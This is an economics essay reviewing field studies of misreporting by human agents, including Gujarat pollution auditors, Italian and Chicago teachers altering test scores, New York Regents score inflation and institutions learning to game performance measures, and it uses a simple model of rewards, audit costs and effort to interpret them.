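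In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. Ordinary plants paid about $480 for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings. At a random half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat $900 from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter earned $700.

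Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated readings at ordinary plants, where the auditors didn't expect it. The legal limit for suspended particles, a kind of air pollution, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors at these plants reported 73 percent of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, and 7 percent above it. The engineers found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. Bunching just below a limit is a common sign of misrecording but doesn't prove it, because plants might spend just enough on filters to comply, or the regulator might have set a limit that most plants could just meet. In either case, though, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

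At least 52 percent of these plants therefore received a false pass, or about seven in eight of those above the limit. The argument that tolerating misreporting can raise effort works best if misreporting is easier for people who worked and were unlucky, but in Gujarat almost any plant could get a good mark.

The engineers also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had reported. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just below the limit took an auditor less work than measuring and documenting a very low one. Some of the false readings therefore saved the auditor work without benefiting the plant.

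The new terms made the auditors much more accurate. The table shows the approximate share of all air and water pollutant readings combined that were within the legal limits.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants under the new terms | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Auditors arranged their visits in advance and the engineers didn't, so some plants may have cleaned up only for the auditor, which would be gaming rather than miscoding. But auditors under the new terms also arranged their visits in advance, and the gap there was only 5 points, so temporary clean-ups probably explain little of the gap at ordinary plants.

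Some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to record a reading as within the limit if the plant was under the new terms, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Their cost estimates suggest that the higher fee alone wouldn't have been enough. Taking the readings properly cost an auditor about $520 more per audit, but the new terms raised the average fee by only about $420. An auditor who cared only about money would have kept the extra fee and gone on inventing readings, unless he feared the checks. The accuracy bonus seems to have helped too, because recorded pollution at these plants rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began. That comparison is over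 time, not between randomly assigned groups, so something else may have changed then.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants whose auditors had worked under the new terms. Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution hardly differed. The plants discharged as much waste water as before, so they seem to have cleaned it better. This is good evidence that agents make less effort when misreporting is easy, since the researchers changed only the auditors' terms.

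Yet the share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities less than 10 percent of the time when its own inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but over 70 percent of the time when they found one more than ten times the limit.

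The model with one teacher and two signals predicts the same pattern. In that model, a good signal is worth the smaller of *R* and *k* to the teacher. For a slightly dirty plant, *R* was small because a bad reading rarely had serious consequences, so the plant had little reason to clean up even when false readings became harder to get. A very dirty plant had a large *R*, but it had little reason to clean up while *k* was low. If this is right, the regulator could now get slightly dirty plants to clean up by punishing small violations more, which would have achieved little when false readings were easy to get.

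The size of the effect is uncertain. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1 percent of readings cuts the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had long records of violations. They estimate the gross benefits of the new system at about $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but call these figures far from definitive. Over a longer period, the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

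### When misrecording saves work

The Italian teachers who filled in false answer sheets had almost nothing to gain from higher scores. INVALSI, the testing agency, sent outside monitors to about a fifth of school institutions, chosen at random, so researchers could see how these teachers responded when misrecording became riskier. Angrist and colleagues flagged classes with unusually high average scores, little variation between pupils, few unanswered questions and many similar answer sheets. By this measure, about 14 percent of classes in southern Italy had manipulated mathematics scores, compared with 2 percent elsewhere.

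In the south, monitors reduced the share of classes flagged as suspicious by 6 percentage points and the average mathematics score by 0.18 standard deviations. Together, these figures imply that manipulation raised a class's score by about 3 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. The likely reason is that the statistical flag misses some manipulated classes and wrongly marks some honest ones. In a simulation with data from Veneto, a region where manipulation is rare, Angrist and colleagues found that a perfect score would raise a class's result by about 2.25 standard deviations. At that rate, the fall in southern scores implies that monitors prevented manipulation in about 8 percent of classes.

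Monitors also seem to have made school staff record information more diligently. Staff had to supply information about pupils' families, and in the south they left out the mother's occupation for 19 percent of pupils. A monitor reduced this share by 3 percentage points. But the monitors came only for the tests, after the year's teaching, so the experiment can't show whether monitoring improves teaching.

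The misrecording also made small classes look more effective than they were. In southern Italy, classes with ten fewer pupils scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher in mathematics, but their manipulation rate was also about 5 percentage points higher. Once Angrist and colleagues accounted for the manipulation, the advantage of small classes disappeared. They suggest that several teachers often share the work of copying out a large class's answers, so each worries that colleagues might notice manipulation. In their model of the grading, teachers invent every answer when the risk of discovery is close to zero and none when it is high enough. A ministry that trusted the scores might have hired many more teachers without improving learning.

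In the earlier notation, these teachers had a negative *k*, because inventing a good mark was less trouble than recording the real one. Reducing the bonus until *R* is no larger than *k* cannot work here, since even a bonus of zero is too large. An evaluator has to make honest recording easier, check the records, or give the job to someone else.

### Higher stakes in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for Chicago classes whose scores fluctuated unexpectedly and whose pupils gave suspiciously similar patterns of answers. Either sign alone could be innocent, since an excellent teacher may produce a sudden gain and pupils who learned the same mistake may give the same wrong answer, but a class with both is harder to explain. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of Chicago's elementary school classrooms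 each year. Angrist and colleagues put the figure for Italy as a whole at roughly 5 percent, though teachers there probably had different motives.

Jacob and Levitt found that cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research in the US, describes how large the incentives had become. Teachers in some Californian schools could earn up to $25,000 for large gains in test scores, and in other states a school with years of very bad results might require all its staff to reapply for their jobs.

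This finding supports the assumption that people misreport more when *R* rises relative to *k*, but it doesn't show what happened to teaching. Higher stakes may have led some teachers to prepare better lessons and others to change answers, or the same teachers to do both. Jacob and Levitt also blame sharp cut-offs, where one more correct answer can completely change a teacher's or school's reward, and this is an argument for changing the scoring rule.

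### Pupils who pass by mistake

Misrecorded scores on New York's Regents Examinations, which pupils take to graduate from high school, give some evidence on what people do after receiving a false good mark. Pupils' own schools graded these exams until 2013. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found that teachers had systematically raised scores just below important cut-offs.

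The method relies on the number of pupils changing smoothly from one score to the next. Suppose about 1,000 pupils should get each score near a pass mark of 65, but 600 get a 64 and 1,400 get a 65. Teachers have apparently moved 400 pupils up by a point, or 40 percent of those who should have narrowly failed. The counts can't identify which pupils' scores were changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers inflated about 40 percent of scores near the cut-offs. The manipulation stopped after a series of reforms, including a move to central grading, so it is unlikely that pupils had produced the pattern themselves.

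Dee and colleagues compared results before and after the reforms and found that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. They think inflation helped weaker pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, and hurt stronger ones because nobody pushed them to learn the basics properly.

The gain in graduation does not by itself show that generous marking keeps pupils working, because a pass on an exit exam counts directly towards graduation. A pupil could graduate because of a false mark without doing any more work. Some pupils whom a fail would have discouraged probably did stay at school and complete their other courses. But according to the Fordham Institute's *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation in New York*, inflation often spared pupils from retaking the exam. For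 a pupil who would have studied harder and passed the second time, the false mark replaced that effort. Taking an advanced course is a better sign of effort than graduating, and fewer pupils did that.

Teachers were also more likely to inflate a score near the cut-off if the pupil was generally a high achiever, perhaps because they thought a good pupil who narrowly failed had had a bad day. This resembles the earlier case in which only teachers who worked could correct bad luck, so the chance of an inflated score may have given pupils some reason to work. But pupils would have had to know that good work during the year could get their exam score raised, and the fall in advanced courses suggests that the overall effect on stronger pupils was bad.

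### Learning how to misreport

People may need years to discover how to exploit a measure. *Learning to Game the System* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2020) cites studies by Courty and Marschke of job-training centres in the United States. The Department of Labor began to judge the centres by a set of measures in the 1980s, and the centres eventually learned to time trainees' graduations to make their results look better, diverting resources from training to do so. This is direct evidence that misreporting drives out effort, because the two competed for the same resources. The department responded by repeatedly changing the date on which it recorded whether a trainee had a job.

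Li and colleagues also mention Hood's study of public hospitals in the United Kingdom in the late 1990s, which often met their targets by adopting procedures that made care much worse. At General Electric, employees' ratings of one another helped distinguish good managers from bad ones for a few years, until people learned to arrange good ratings for everyone. Someone evaluating that system in its first two years might have considered it a success.

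In Li and colleagues' model, a worker has two tasks, and the firm's measure is more sensitive to one than to the other, but nobody knows which. If he neglects a task and nobody notices, he learns that he can probably go on neglecting it. Suppose neglecting a task saves him 1 a year, but he has an even chance of picking the task the measure covers, in which case he loses a job worth 6 to him. In the first year he loses 2 on average (1 − ½ × 6 = −2). But half the time he also saves 1 in every later year until the measure changes. Neglecting a task is therefore worthwhile if he expects the measure to last more than four further years.

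The firm can prevent this by giving its measure at least a one-in-five chance of being replaced at the end of each year. It doesn't need to suspect anyone of gaming, because the chance of replacement makes whatever a worker might learn about the measure less valuable. Li and colleagues find that random replacement can be the best policy if a new measure isn't too expensive. If workers mostly discover a measure's weaknesses by doing their jobs, it can be better to keep the measure for a fixed time and then replace it, even though some workers will exploit it towards the end.

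### Why the costs remain unknown

None of these studies measured both *c* and *k*, so none can show exactly where effort would collapse or recover. For example, the teacher with a bonus of 10 raises her chance of a good signal by 0.4 when she works. If researchers see that she idles and miscodes without audits, but works and records honestly with them, they can infer that *c* is at most 4 and that the audits raised *k* to at least 10. But if *c* is 2, a *k* of 5 would have been enough to make her work, and if *c* is 3.8, *k* would have had to be 9.5. The ministry therefore can't tell whether half the audits would have produced the same teaching.

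As in Wu and Bayer's laboratory contests, the rate of misrecording doesn't show what kind of equilibrium people are in. If 5 percent of classes have false scores, one teacher in twenty may find it easy to lie, or identical teachers may each lie one year in twenty. Schools may also have settled into different habits, with lying common in some and absent in others. Following the same teachers for several years would help separate the first two cases, since the same names would keep appearing only in the first case, but the Italian data don't follow the same classes from year to year.

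None of this work has properly tested the argument for tolerance either, because that would require intermediate values of *k*, like those at which the teacher worked and still miscoded bad signals. The experiment in Gujarat compared plants whose auditors faced almost no checks with plants whose auditors had a fifth of their readings checked and also worked under new pay and assignment rules. The regulator could instead check 2 percent of readings at some plants, 5 percent at others and 20 percent at the rest, keeping everything else the same, to see whether plants clean up before their auditors become fully honest.
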